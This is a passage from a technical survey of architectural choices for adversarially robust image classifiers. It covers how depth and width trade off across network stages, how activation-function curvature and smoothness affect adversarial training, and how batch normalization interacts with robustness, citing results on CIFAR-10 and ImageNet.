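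Huang and colleagues came closer to explaining the pattern by running PGD-20 on the test images and measuring sensitivity, or how far the output moved relative to the change in the input. Shrinking the last stage lowered the network's sensitivity and made more predictions stable under attack. Narrowing the first stage made that stage's own blocks less sensitive but not the whole network. Narrowing the second stage reduced overall sensitivity but worsened clean accuracy and stability. The wide early stages of WRN-34-R were more sensitive than those of WRN-34-12, but its narrow last stage more than offset this. Huang and colleagues suggest that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output, but this is a conjecture that their bound does not support.

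### Depth and the starting weights

Zhu and colleagues also found that the effect of depth depends on the initial weights. Their theory covers fully connected ReLU networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. With d inputs, o outputs and m units per hidden layer, their full bound on the average response to a small random perturbation is of order

$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{H^3m}{d}}\;e^{-m/H^3}+\sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}\right)\gamma^{\,H-2}$$

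γ is 1 with He initialization and 1/√2 with LeCun initialization, an older rule that sets σ = √(1/m). ReLU sets about half the numbers in a layer to zero, which halves their average square, and He initialization doubles the variance of the weights to compensate. Under LeCun initialization, the signal and any perturbation fade from layer to layer.

For a network with MNIST's dimensions (784 inputs and 10 outputs) and 1,000 units per layer, going from 5 to 10 layers raises the bound under He initialization from about 0.12 to 13, ignoring constant factors. Under LeCun initialization, depth eventually helps because γ shrinks the bound exponentially, but at this width the bound rises until about 11 layers before it falls.

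Zhu and colleagues checked the direction of the effect on networks with 2 to 10 layers. The measured response grew with depth under He initialization and shrank under LeCun initialization. They note that the fading signal behind this low sensitivity also makes deep LeCun networks hard to train. For two-layer networks that start from much smaller weights and move far from them, they proved that extra width reduces the response early in training. These results concern ordinary training, so they don't show which networks do best after adversarial training.

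### Trading width for depth at equal computation

Huang, Lu and colleagues studied the question by adversarially training more than 1,200 residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, repeating their experiments with different random seeds. They usually trained for 100 epochs using TRADES with β = 6. They measured robustness with PGD-20, AutoAttack, a one-step attack and a 40-step Carlini–Wagner attack.

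To study depth, researchers gave each of three stages one of seven block counts, from 2 to 11, and trained all 343 combinations. To study width, they did the same with eight widening factors, from 4 to 20, and trained all 512 combinations. Total depth and total width hardly predicted robustness by themselves. Networks that required the same amount of computation differed considerably in robustness, depending on how blocks and channels were divided among the stages.

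Huang, Lu and colleagues then ranked the networks at each level of total depth or width and averaged the settings of the best ones. The best depth settings had blocks in the ratio 2:2:1 across the three stages, and the best widening factors were in the ratio 2:2.5:1. Because the base number of channels doubles from stage to stage, the second stage has the most channels and the last stage has somewhat fewer. As in the earlier grid of 125 networks, the best results came from reducing the last stage, though by less than in 9-7-1.

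The remaining choice is how much to spend on depth and how much on width. Writing D for the total number of blocks and W for the sum of the three widening factors, Huang, Lu and colleagues defined the depth share

$$r_D=\frac{D}{D+W}$$

They varied r_D, the total number of blocks divided by the sum of the blocks and widening factors, from 0.3 to nearly 0.95 at a fixed number of operations. Robust accuracy rose until r_D reached about 0.7 and then fell quickly. Their rule, RobustScaling, combines an r_D of 0.7 with the two ratios to determine the network that fits a given computing budget. The smallest network, for 5 billion operations, has 14-14-7 blocks and widening factors 5-7-3. The blocks sum to 35 and the factors to 15, so r_D is 35/50 = 0.7. Dividing 15 in the ratio 2:2.5:1 gives about 5.45, 6.82 and 2.73, which round to 5-7-3. The last stage performs only about 6% of this network's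 operations.

The value 0.7 depends on the units chosen for width, because the depth share adds blocks to widening factors. Measured this way, though, the standard networks are well below the optimum in this experiment. WRN-28-10 has a depth share of 0.29, and even the 70-layer WRN-70-16 reaches only 0.41.

RobustScaling improved ordinary wide residual networks by about two points at equal computation. The smallest scaled network was more robust than WRN-70-16, which needs eight times as many operations and has 14 times as many parameters. It was about as robust as WRN-34-R while using roughly a quarter of the parameters and operations. The earlier attempt to combine depth and width settings failed, perhaps because each setting was best when the other dimension was left unchanged. RobustScaling instead trades depth against width within a fixed budget.

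### Four stages on ImageNet

Networks for ImageNet usually have four stages, so the three-stage ratios don't apply to them directly. Peng, Xu and colleagues (*RobArch*, 2023) trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet and kept most of them near the 26 million parameters of ResNet-50. To make this feasible, they used a fast form of adversarial training with a one-step attack and only 15 epochs. They then compared the networks under a 10-step attack.

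In a sample of 36 depth settings, three-stage and four-stage networks were about equally robust, five-stage networks were worse, and the single six-stage network was much worse. In the best four-stage pattern, the number of blocks increased over the first three stages and dropped sharply in the fourth. Changing ResNet-50's blocks per stage from 3-4-6-3 to 5-8-13-1 raised robust accuracy from 30.4% to 33.3% and clean accuracy from 56.1% to 57.4%.

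The same group turned this into a more general rule in *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu et al., 2023). In each stage except the last, they divide the number of channels in the 3 × 3 convolutions, Wᵢ, by the number of blocks, Dᵢ, and then average the results. For a network with n stages, this gives

$$\text{width-to-depth ratio}=\frac{W_1/D_1+W_2/D_2+\dots+W_{n-1}/D_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

One study sampled networks at random, with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks per stage and up to 1,000 channels. It computed each network's width-to-depth ratio by dividing channels by blocks in each stage and averaging over every stage but the last. The networks in the top tenth at every attack budget had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 channels in its first three stages, so its ratio is (64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6)/3 = 32. A network with 5-8-13-1 blocks and 36, 72, 140 and 270 channels has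 a ratio of 9.0 and almost exactly as many parameters as ResNet-50. It reached 33.9% robust accuracy, 3.3 points more than ResNet-50. Repeated runs varied by only about 0.1 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The formula can also be applied to the CIFAR-10 networks, using the channels of their 3 × 3 convolutions:

| Network | Blocks | Channels | Width-to-depth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
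| WRN-28-10 | 4-4-4 | 160-320-640 | 60 |
| WRN-70-16 | 11-11-11 | 256-512-1,024 | 35 |
| Smallest RobustScaling network | 14-14-7 | 80-224-192 | 10.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 3-4-6-3 | 64-128-256-512 | 32 |
| Reshaped ResNet-50 | 5-8-13-1 | 36-72-140-270 | 9.0 |

RobustScaling was developed with a different dataset, loss and type of block, yet its smallest network falls inside the range found on ImageNet. This agreement is better evidence for deep, narrow networks than either study alone.

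It is less clear how deep a network should be. When Peng and colleagues kept deepening and narrowing their ImageNet networks, training ended in catastrophic overfitting, in which a network resists the one-step attack used in training but loses its robustness to stronger attacks. The useful limit on depth may therefore depend partly on training with a one-step attack. Whether additional parameters were better used for depth or width also changed with network size. When the network grew from 26 to 46 million parameters, extra depth gave 42.1% robust accuracy and extra width gave 41.4%. When it grew from 46 to 104 million, extra width gave 43.8%, while two deeper alternatives with about the same number of parameters reached 43.1% and 42.9%.

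### Very deep networks

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, went much deeper without such a collapse. They trained residual networks on ImageNet with a 30-step attack and a budget of 16/255, four times the usual one, and tested them with 2,000 steps:

| Layers | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1 | 42.2 |
| 200 | 63.5 | 43.8 |
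| 338 | 65.4 | 44.6 |
| 518 | 66.7 | 46.2 |
| 638 | 67.2 | 46.7 |

These robust accuracies are not comparable with other ImageNet results, because the attack had to push each image toward one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. In this experiment, adversarial training gained more from depth than ordinary training did. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy in adversarial training, but only 0.5 points of clean accuracy in ordinary training.

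But each deeper network also had more parameters and used more computation. The experiment shows that adding layers helps, but not whether wider layers would have helped as much with the same parameters and computation. The gains are also modest compared with the effect of the training recipe. Halving the batch size alone, from 4,096 to 2,048 images, raised the 152-layer network's robust accuracy by 1.1 points, about a quarter of the gain from quadrupling depth.

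### How depth can help while the bound rises

The Lipschitz bound is an upper limit on a network's sensitivity. Adversarial training penalizes the actual sensitivity, so an extra layer can raise the bound while the network's response to an attack stays small. Robust accuracy also requires predicting the right label. Xie and Yuille's networks gained about five points of clean accuracy along with their robustness, so the deeper ones may simply have fitted a hard task better.

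The experiments also differ in what they hold constant. Xie and Yuille let the network grow as they added layers, while Huang, Lu and colleagues kept computation fixed, so their deeper networks were also narrower. Adding blocks to the last stage of WRN-34-10 made it less robust, although adding them to the first two stages helped. Summarizing these results as the effect of depth in general would omit those differences.

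Without adversarial training, nothing in the loss reduces sensitivity, and extra depth may do more harm. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that deeper neural networks for detecting computer network intrusions were easier to fool on average. These detectors work on traffic data, so they are only loosely comparable to image classifiers. Traditional bounds on the gap between training and test performance rise steeply with network size, which can be too pessimistic. In *Concave Certificates* (2026), the gap stayed under control as small convolutional networks trained against a one-step attack were made deeper and wider.

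No one has explained why the last stage should be the small one. A large last stage may cause overfitting, since that stage holds most of the parameters, but the results of Huang and colleagues only partly support this. Between its best point and the end of TRADES training, WRN-34-12 lost 3.4 points under AutoAttack and WRN-34-R lost 2.6, but with plain PGD training WRN-34-R lost slightly more. WRN-34-R's lead shrank to 0.6 points when they added 500,000 extra images, which should reduce overfitting. The WRN-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million samples has 15 blocks in every stage and far outscores all the networks in this section on CIFAR-10. None of these studies tested the division among stages by itself with that much data.

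## Activation functions

Unlike reshaping a network, changing its activation function leaves the parameters in place and adds almost no computation, but it can still have a large effect on robustness. In a ResNet-50 trained against a one-step attack on ImageNet, replacing ReLU with a smooth function called SiLU raised robust accuracy by 9.3 points, while tripling the network's depth raised it by 6.4. On CIFAR-10 the same replacement has sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and researchers disagree about which property of the function matters.

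### Formulas and slopes

Most comparisons involve four functions:

| Function | Formula | Slope | Largest second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 below zero, 1 above | none: the slope jumps |
| Softplus | (1/α) · log(1 + exp(αx)) | s(αx) | α/4 |
| SiLU | x · s(x) | s(x) + x · s(x) · (1 − s(x)) | 0.5 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | Φ(x) + x · φ(x) | about 0.80 |

Here s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density functions. All four activation functions are close to zero for large negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones, so they differ mainly around zero. In softplus, α sets how sharp the bend is, and the function approaches ReLU as α grows. SiLU (also called Swish) and GELU (the usual choice in vision transformers) dip slightly below zero for negative inputs.

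Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the slope of every activation it passes through. Suppose a unit receives −0.01 and a small perturbation could push it to +0.01. With ReLU, the slope is 0 at the first value and 1 at the second, so the unit contributes nothing to the gradient at the starting point, even though the perturbation could activate it. With softplus at α = 10, the slope only rises from about 0.475 to 0.525, so the gradient stays informative over the whole step. The second derivative measures how fast the slope changes, and researchers in this area call its largest value "curvature". For the three smooth functions, this maximum occurs at zero.

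### Smooth adversarial training

Xie and colleagues suspected that the jump in ReLU's slope at zero weakens adversarial training. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs against a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255, then measured robust accuracy with 200 steps of PGD. They first kept ReLU in the forward pass but used the slope of softplus (α = 10) in the backward pass for the attack, the weight update or both. Each change improved robust accuracy by itself, and together they raised it from 33.0% to 36.9%.

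Further measurements support both halves of this explanation. The smooth slope made the one-step attack stronger, cutting the accuracy of a network with ordinary training to 12.9%, compared with 16.9% for the usual attack. The difference was only 0.7 points against an adversarially trained network. Using the smooth slope in the weight update lowered the final training loss from 2.71 to 2.59. Training the ReLU network for twice as long lowered the loss nearly as much, to 2.62, but reduced robust accuracy by 1.8 points, so the ReLU network wasn't simply undertrained.

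Xie and colleagues next used the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes, a method they call smooth adversarial training. This removes the mismatch between the function the network computes and the gradient used to train it. Softplus reached 38.7% robust accuracy and SiLU reached 42.3%, the best result. SiLU's clean accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 68.8% for ReLU.

Smooth functions also respond to negative inputs, which ReLU ignores, and that might have caused the gain. To check, Xie and colleagues built a function that is zero for every negative input and still has a continuous slope:

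$$\mathrm{SmoothReLU}(x)=x-\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(\alpha x+1)\quad\text{for } x\ge 0$$

It reached 40.3%, so most of the improvement doesn't need responses to negative inputs.

A second control used ELU, which equals x for positive inputs and a(eˣ − 1) for negative ones. ELU is smooth only at a = 1, where it reached 41.1% robust accuracy. At a = 2, its slope jumps from 2 to 1 at zero, and robust accuracy fell to 33.2%, almost exactly ReLU's level. CELU, a variant that is smooth for every a, lost at most half a point over the same range. ELU's drop may be partly due to amplified perturbations rather than lost smoothness, because ELU with a = 2 can double a small change in its input, whereas CELU's slope never exceeds 1.

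Gradient masking probably doesn't explain SiLU's score. Accuracy fell from 48.7% under 5 attack steps to 42.7% under 50, then settled at 42.3% under 200, and a budget of 16/255 defeated the network completely. However, these ImageNet checks used only PGD and no gradient-free attack.

SiLU's lead over ReLU shrank as the network grew, from 9.3 points for ResNet-50 to 6.6 for ResNet-152 and 4.9 for a deeper and wider network that also took larger images. The best network, an EfficientNet-L1 with SiLU, reached 58.6% robust and 82.2% clean accuracy, compared with 47.0% and 72.7% for the previous record. That improvement also reflects a much stronger architecture and longer training with more regularization.

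Some theory supports the preference for smoothness. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) studies attacks that change only a few pixels. Its analysis adds a constant to the usual smoothness assumptions to account for the jump in a ReLU network's gradient, and derives a more rugged loss surface for adversarial training. The result concerns bounds, so it doesn't predict how many points a smooth function should gain.

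Results on CIFAR-10 were more mixed. Xie and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with a one-step attack and tested it with AutoAttack. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did markedly worse than ReLU. SiLU and ELU also fitted the training set less well, with training error 4.1 and 10.6 points higher, respectively. Softplus, GELU, SiLU and ELU are all smooth, so smoothness alone cannot explain these differences.

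### Low curvature and overfitting

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, proposed that the amount of curvature matters more than smoothness. Their argument starts from a two-class network with one hidden layer. Let c be the margin by which the network classifies an image correctly, g the gradient of the output with respect to the image, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. If a second-order approximation holds, the smallest perturbation that changes the label has a Euclidean length of at least

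$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, this distance is close to 1 when ν is near zero, but only 0.5 when ν = 4. In the two-layer network, the matrix of second derivatives is proportional to the second derivative of the activation function. Lower curvature should therefore push the decision boundary further away if the margin and the gradient stay the same, but they may not, because a flatter activation also changes how well the network can fit its data.

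To test the idea, Singla and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against a 10-step attack and tested them with PGD-20. One experiment used x · s(αx), a version of SiLU with adjustable sharpness, whose largest second derivative is α/2. These are the results at the end of training, with ReLU for comparison:

| Activation | Curvature | Robust accuracy, training set (%) | Robust accuracy, test set (%) | Gap (points) |
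|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00 | 45.24 | 1.76 |
| α = 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 56.15 | 48.91 | 7.24 |
| α = 2 | 1 | 69.65 | 49.60 | 20.05 |
| α = 4 | 2 | 83.00 | 49.92 | 33.08 |
| α = 10 | 5 | 89.20 | 50.63 | 38.57 |
| ReLU | infinite | 82.46 | 49.25 | 33.21 |

Low curvature shrank the gap between training and test accuracy by lowering training accuracy. Test accuracy rose with curvature all the way to α = 10.

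An activation function with a corner can limit robust overfitting as well as a smooth one can. LeakyReLU has a corner at zero, like ReLU, but multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope. Singla and colleagues treat the difference between its two slopes as an approximate curvature. When they halved that difference by raising the negative slope from 0 to 0.5, the robust generalization gap fell from 33 points to 4.

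Early stopping removes most of SiLU's advantage over ReLU. At its best checkpoint on CIFAR-10, the ReLU network scored 51.06% and the SiLU network 49.41%. On CIFAR-100 their best scores were nearly equal, at 25.91% and 25.82%, but by the end of training ReLU had dropped to 18.81% and SiLU only to 24.29%. SiLU's practical benefit was that training could run to the end, which gave it slightly higher clean accuracy than the early-stopped ReLU network. Low curvature helped mainly in narrow networks. A wide residual network with SiLU and a width factor of 4 matched a ReLU network with a width factor of 15, but ReLU caught up at large widths.

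### Learned activation functions

If neither a very flat nor a very sharp function is always best, training could choose the shape. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, made α a learnable parameter shared by the whole network. They first looked for useful shapes by varying α in networks with ordinary training and attacking them weakly, since a strong attack would have defeated all of them. Two features helped: positive outputs for negative inputs, and curvature that was high but finite. They combined both in a function called PSSiLU:

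$$\mathrm{PSSiLU}(x)=\frac{x\,\big(s(\alpha x)-b\big)}{1-b}$$

The parameter α controls how sharp the bend is. The parameter b, between 0 and 1, tilts the negative side upward. Setting b = 0 gives SiLU with adjustable sharpness. Dai and colleagues added a penalty on b because training without one worked much worse.

They trained WRN-28-10 with a 10-step attack on CIFAR-10, with and without six million synthetic images, and tested it with AutoAttack:

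| Activation | CIFAR-10 only (%) | With synthetic images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 45.98 | 59.27 |
| SiLU | 47.51 | 55.10 |
| Softplus, α = 1 | 44.41 | 49.14 |
| SiLU with learned α | 47.03 | 60.37 |
| Softplus with learned α | 46.68 | 60.94 |
| PSSiLU | 48.26 | 61.96 |

SiLU beat ReLU by 1.5 points on the small dataset and lost by 4.2 on the large one. This is consistent with the account of Singla and colleagues, in which a low-curvature activation restrains overfitting. That restraint helps with 50,000 images, but with six million more there is less overfitting to restrain, and the poorer fit remains. The learned functions moved toward the shape of ReLU during training, and so toward higher curvature. With synthetic images, they clearly outperformed their fixed versions.

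PSSiLU's lead over SiLU with learned α is harder to explain, because b ended up at zero in the trained networks, which makes the two functions identical. PSSiLU still scored 1.6 points higher on WRN-28-10 and 3.0 points higher on an 18-layer network. Dai and colleagues suggest that the extra parameter helps the optimizer reach a better solution. Chance could also account for part of the difference, since they trained each network with one random seed and chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on the test set. With 500,000 extra real images in place of the synthetic ones, PSSiLU on WRN-28-10 scored 53.8%, below ReLU's 55.5%.

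### Weight decay and the longer recipe

A comparison of activation functions under one fixed training recipe may favor the function that suits it best. Weight decay is a likely source of this bias, because Xie and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁴ for every function and Singla and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴. In their study of more than a thousand residual networks, Huang, Lu and colleagues therefore tried 1 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ with each of ReLU, SiLU, softplus and GELU, and compared the functions at their best settings.

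For most combinations of dataset and network size, smooth functions did not improve on ReLU under the 100-epoch baseline recipe. Huang, Lu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a recipe that ran for 400 epochs and evaluated a running average of the weights. Under this recipe, the smooth functions, especially SiLU, improved meaningfully on ReLU. The longer recipe also changed the batch size, the learning rate and the step size of the training attack, so it is unclear from the experiment which change favored SiLU. Huang, Lu and colleagues kept ReLU in their final design.

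Smooth activation functions did well only when Huang, Lu and colleagues exempted batch normalization's learned scale and shift from weight decay. Many training programs apply weight decay to these parameters along with all the others.

A likely reason is that weight decay shrinks the learned scale, and with it the inputs to the activation function. ReLU keeps its shape when its inputs shrink. For inputs of 0.1 and −0.1 it gives 0.1 and 0, and the next layer can make up for the smaller size with larger weights. For the same inputs, SiLU gives 0.0525 and −0.0475, which is nearly the straight line x/2, so a network of such units loses much of its ability to represent a curved decision boundary. Exempting the scale from weight decay lets the inputs stay large enough to reach the part of SiLU that bends.

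*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi et al., 2025) compared eleven activation functions in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, and ReLU also did well there. Several alternatives beat ReLU on clean or robust accuracy, but none beat it on both. This evidence is weaker because the study measured robustness with a one-step attack and the defense added random noise to the test images.

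### A search for the best curvature

The results so far suggest that curvature can be too low as well as too high. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) searched directly for the best curvature. They used three families of functions, each with adjustable sharpness α: softplus, SiLU, and a third that they obtained by differentiating the SiLU family and multiplying by x. The largest second derivatives are α/4, α/2 and α, respectively. For each family, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with α from 1 to 50 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

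At the same α, the three families gave quite different results. But when Yu, Su and Zhu plotted robust accuracy against curvature, the three curves nearly coincided up to a curvature of about 15, and all peaked between 4 and 10. The SiLU family peaked in the same range with two other training methods, with WRN-28-10 and on CIFAR-100. At a curvature of 7, the three families scored between 54.5% and 54.8%, compared with 51.4% for ReLU, 51.7% for GELU and 48.1% for ordinary SiLU.

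Each score comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The overall rise and fall is more credible than any one score because it appears across many neighboring values. The three-point lead over ReLU and GELU is less certain because Yu, Su and Zhu tuned the curvature of their own functions but not of the standard ones.

Their explanation concerns the sharpness of the loss as a function of the weights, which other research has linked to poor performance on test data. For a fully connected network with squared loss, they show that the second derivative of the loss with respect to a single weight contains terms proportional to the activation's second derivative. They then measured the typical size of the loss's second derivatives in residual networks and found it smallest when the activation's curvature was between 4 and 10. These networks had ordinary training, though,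 so the link to adversarial training is indirect. The formula also doesn't clearly explain why sharpness should rise again at low curvature. Yu, Su and Zhu attribute the loss of robustness at low curvature to units that are too close to linear.

An earlier paper from the same group, *RCR-AF* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), explained similar results differently. It introduced a function that is algebraically softplus with its input clipped to a range that narrows as α grows. The function did best at α = 36, where its curvature is 9, scoring 51.96% against 49.82% for ReLU. Yu, Wang and colleagues attributed the gain to the clipping, which limits how complex a function the network can represent. But raising α both tightens the clipping and increases the curvature, so the experiment cannot show which was responsible. They trained for 400 epochs with weight averaging, yet SiLU did no better than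 ReLU, contrary to what Huang, Lu and colleagues found.

If curvature between 4 and 10 were best everywhere, the earlier ImageNet results should show it:

| Activation | Curvature | ImageNet, Xie and colleagues (%) | CIFAR-10, Yu, Su and Zhu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.5 | 42.3 | 48.08 |
| GELU | 0.80 | – | 51.69 |
| ELU | 1 | 41.1 | 43.11 |
| Softplus, α = 10 | 2.5 | 38.7 | – |
| Softplus, α = 28 | 7 | – | 54.57 |
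| ReLU | infinite | 33.0 | 51.37 |

The two columns use different attacks and datasets, so only the order within each column matters. On ImageNet, SiLU, ELU and softplus rank in the reverse of the order the theory predicts. Softplus came closest to the recommended range but did worst of the three. SmoothReLU, which scored 40.3%, started training with a second derivative of about 400 for inputs just above zero, though its α was learnable and may have fallen during training. On CIFAR-10, ELU and GELU have similar curvature but differ by 8.6 points, so other aspects of a function's shape must matter too.

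The CIFAR-10 results of other groups agree better with the proposed range. In Singla and colleagues' sharpness experiment, the best setting had a curvature of 5, and the learned functions of Dai and colleagues moved toward sharper bends. The range of 4 to 10 is therefore a reasonable starting point for convolutional networks on CIFAR, but there is no good evidence for it on ImageNet. On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues tried softplus only with α values of 1 and 10, which both give a curvature below 4. They also trained with a one-step attack, for which an informative gradient may matter more than the best curvature.

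A simple identity makes a universal optimum unlikely in any case:

$$x\,s(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(\alpha x)$$

Making SiLU or softplus sharper is the same as multiplying its input by α and dividing its output by α. In a network with batch normalization before each activation, the learned scale can do the multiplication and the next layer's weights can do the division. Such a network with ordinary SiLU, whose curvature is 0.5, can therefore compute exactly the same function as one with a curvature of 7. α instead changes where training starts and how the learning rate and weight decay act on the network from there, so the best curvature should vary with the training recipe, including how it treats the normalization layers.

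## Batch normalization and its alternatives

Batch normalization controls the size of the numbers that reach each activation function, and nearly all the convolutional networks described so far use it. Researchers have argued that it makes ordinarily trained networks easier to fool and that it interferes with adversarial training. Experiments support the first claim, at least for small perturbations. The harm to adversarial training depends largely on whether training mixes clean and adversarial images, and on how the loss combines the two.

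### Training and test computations

During training, batch normalization transforms each value x in a channel as follows:

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+b$$

Here μ and σ² are the batch mean and variance, γ and b are the learned scale and shift, and the tiny constant c prevents division by zero. Because μ and σ² come from the whole batch, the output for one image depends on the other images in it.

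At test time there may be only one image, so the network uses stored statistics instead. These are running averages that the training program updates after every batch:

$$\hat\mu \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\hat\mu+\tau\mu,\qquad \hat\sigma^2 \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\hat\sigma^2+\tau\sigma^2$$

where τ is a small number. Once training ends, the stored values are constants, and the layer simply multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another. If the stored standard deviation is 0.1 and the scale is 1, the layer makes every change in that channel ten times larger.

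In ordinary training, the batch statistics usually settle close to the stored ones. Xie and Yuille found that this does not happen in adversarial training. In their 152-layer ImageNet network, the means agreed, but on some channels the batch variance still differed from the stored variance. Training with the stored statistics for the last 10 of 110 epochs removed the mismatch and raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%, without extra computation.

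### The effect on ordinarily trained networks

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained networks with and without batch normalization on clean images and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. They mostly used VGG networks, whose design did not depend on batch normalization and which can train without it if they are not too deep. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

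| Layers | Clean accuracy without (%) | Clean accuracy with (%) | Accuracy under PGD without (%) | Accuracy under PGD with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 55.6 | 40.6 |
| 11 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 53.7 | 43.8 |
| 13 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 40.3 | 28.5 |

Batch normalization raised clean accuracy by about one point but lowered accuracy under attack by 10 to 15 points. That drop was 5.4 points for a WRN-28-10 compared with a version that kept only one normalization layer. Among VGG networks pretrained on ImageNet, the normalized versions had 8.5 to 11 points lower top-five accuracy under attack.

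The perturbations in these experiments were small. The CIFAR-10 budget was 0.03 on a pixel scale about four units wide, or roughly 2/255. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 got every attacked image wrong at the usual 8/255. Removing batch normalization is therefore no substitute for adversarial training.

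Galloway and colleagues also checked whether gradient masking was protecting the unnormalized ImageNet networks, by crafting attacks on one network and trying them on another. The deeper unnormalized networks were 6 to 13 points more accurate than the normalized ones against attacks from a normalized VGG-11, but the normalized networks did 5 to 6 points better against attacks from an unnormalized VGG-11. Attacks seem to transfer better between networks of the same kind, so this check only mildly supports the main result.

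### Possible causes

Galloway and colleagues connect their findings to an earlier theory of very wide networks with random weights, in which batch normalization makes gradients grow exponentially with depth. Larger input gradients would make attacks easier. But if this were the main cause, the harm should increase with depth, and in the table it falls from 15.0 points at 8 layers to 9.9 at 11, then rises to 11.8 at 13. The harm also appears with only one normalized layer, where gradients cannot grow over many such layers. In a network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, normalizing one of them cut accuracy under attack from 66.7% to 22.9%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 98%.

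Some of the harm may come from the training recipe. The original paper on batch normalization suggested that networks using it need less of other forms of regularization. Galloway and colleagues enlarged the MNIST images to 56 × 56 pixels and added weight decay. Accuracy under attack rose from 8.6% to 66.2% with batch normalization and from 53.2% to 87.9% without it, so the gap roughly halved.

In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) attribute the increased vulnerability to the features that the network learns. Non-robust features are patterns in an image that predict the label well but change under a tiny perturbation, and an ordinary training loss does not penalize a network for using them. Because a feature's robustness is hard to measure, they measured how close to linear the network is around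 each input. Adding batch normalization consistently lowered both this local linearity and robust accuracy.

Three alternatives that don't use the rest of the batch also lowered robust accuracy, so the problem is not specific to batch statistics. Group normalization splits the channels of each image into groups and computes one mean and variance per group. Layer normalization, the usual choice in transformers, treats all the channels as a single group, and instance normalization treats each channel separately.

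That result fits poorly with a third explanation. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, argue that an attack shifts the distribution of values inside the network, so the stored statistics no longer match it. They tested this by replacing the stored statistics with statistics from the attacked test batch, without retraining. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of about 5/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. On ImageNet, accuracy under PGD rose from 4.4% to 19.0%. The gain was much smaller for VGG-16, from 53.7% to 57.6%.

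The size of these gains depends on how the attack was computed. If it used gradients through the stored statistics, switching to batch statistics afterwards means that the attack is tested on a slightly different network from the one it was computed for. All five attacks in the experiment also rely on gradients, so their results cannot rule out gradient masking.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that shifted statistics are not the main cause of errors under attack. In a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, random noise of size 16/255 moved the statistics about as far as an adversarial perturbation of the same size, but the network classified 86.6% of the noisy images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

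Batch statistics are impractical at test time because estimating them reliably takes a large batch. Awais and colleagues therefore designed a replacement layer, RobustNorm, and report that it improves accuracy under attack while keeping the benefits of batch normalization.

### Mixing clean and adversarial images

In the method of Mądry and colleagues, the network trains only on adversarial images. An older approach trains on both kinds and averages their losses:

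$$\tfrac12\,\ell(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12\,\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Including clean images in adversarial training ought to improve clean accuracy, but Xie and Yuille found that it badly damaged robustness. Their 152-layer network reached only 20.9% accuracy against the 2,000-step ImageNet attack described earlier, which has a budget of 16/255. Removing the clean images from training raised accuracy against this attack to 39.2%.

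Xie and Yuille proposed the two-domain hypothesis, which holds that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions and that one set of statistics cannot describe both. To test it, they gave each batch normalization layer separate statistics, scales and shifts for clean and adversarial images, while sharing all the convolutions. They call this mixture batch normalization. They also tested the hypothesis by replacing batch normalization with group normalization, which computes statistics for each image separately.

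| Training images | Normalization | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | Batch | 62.3 | 39.2 |
| Both | Batch, shared | – | 20.9 |
| Both | Batch, separate; adversarial set at test | 64.4 | 38.3 |
| Both | Batch, separate; clean set at test | 79.3 | – |
| Both | Group | 67.5 | 39.0 |

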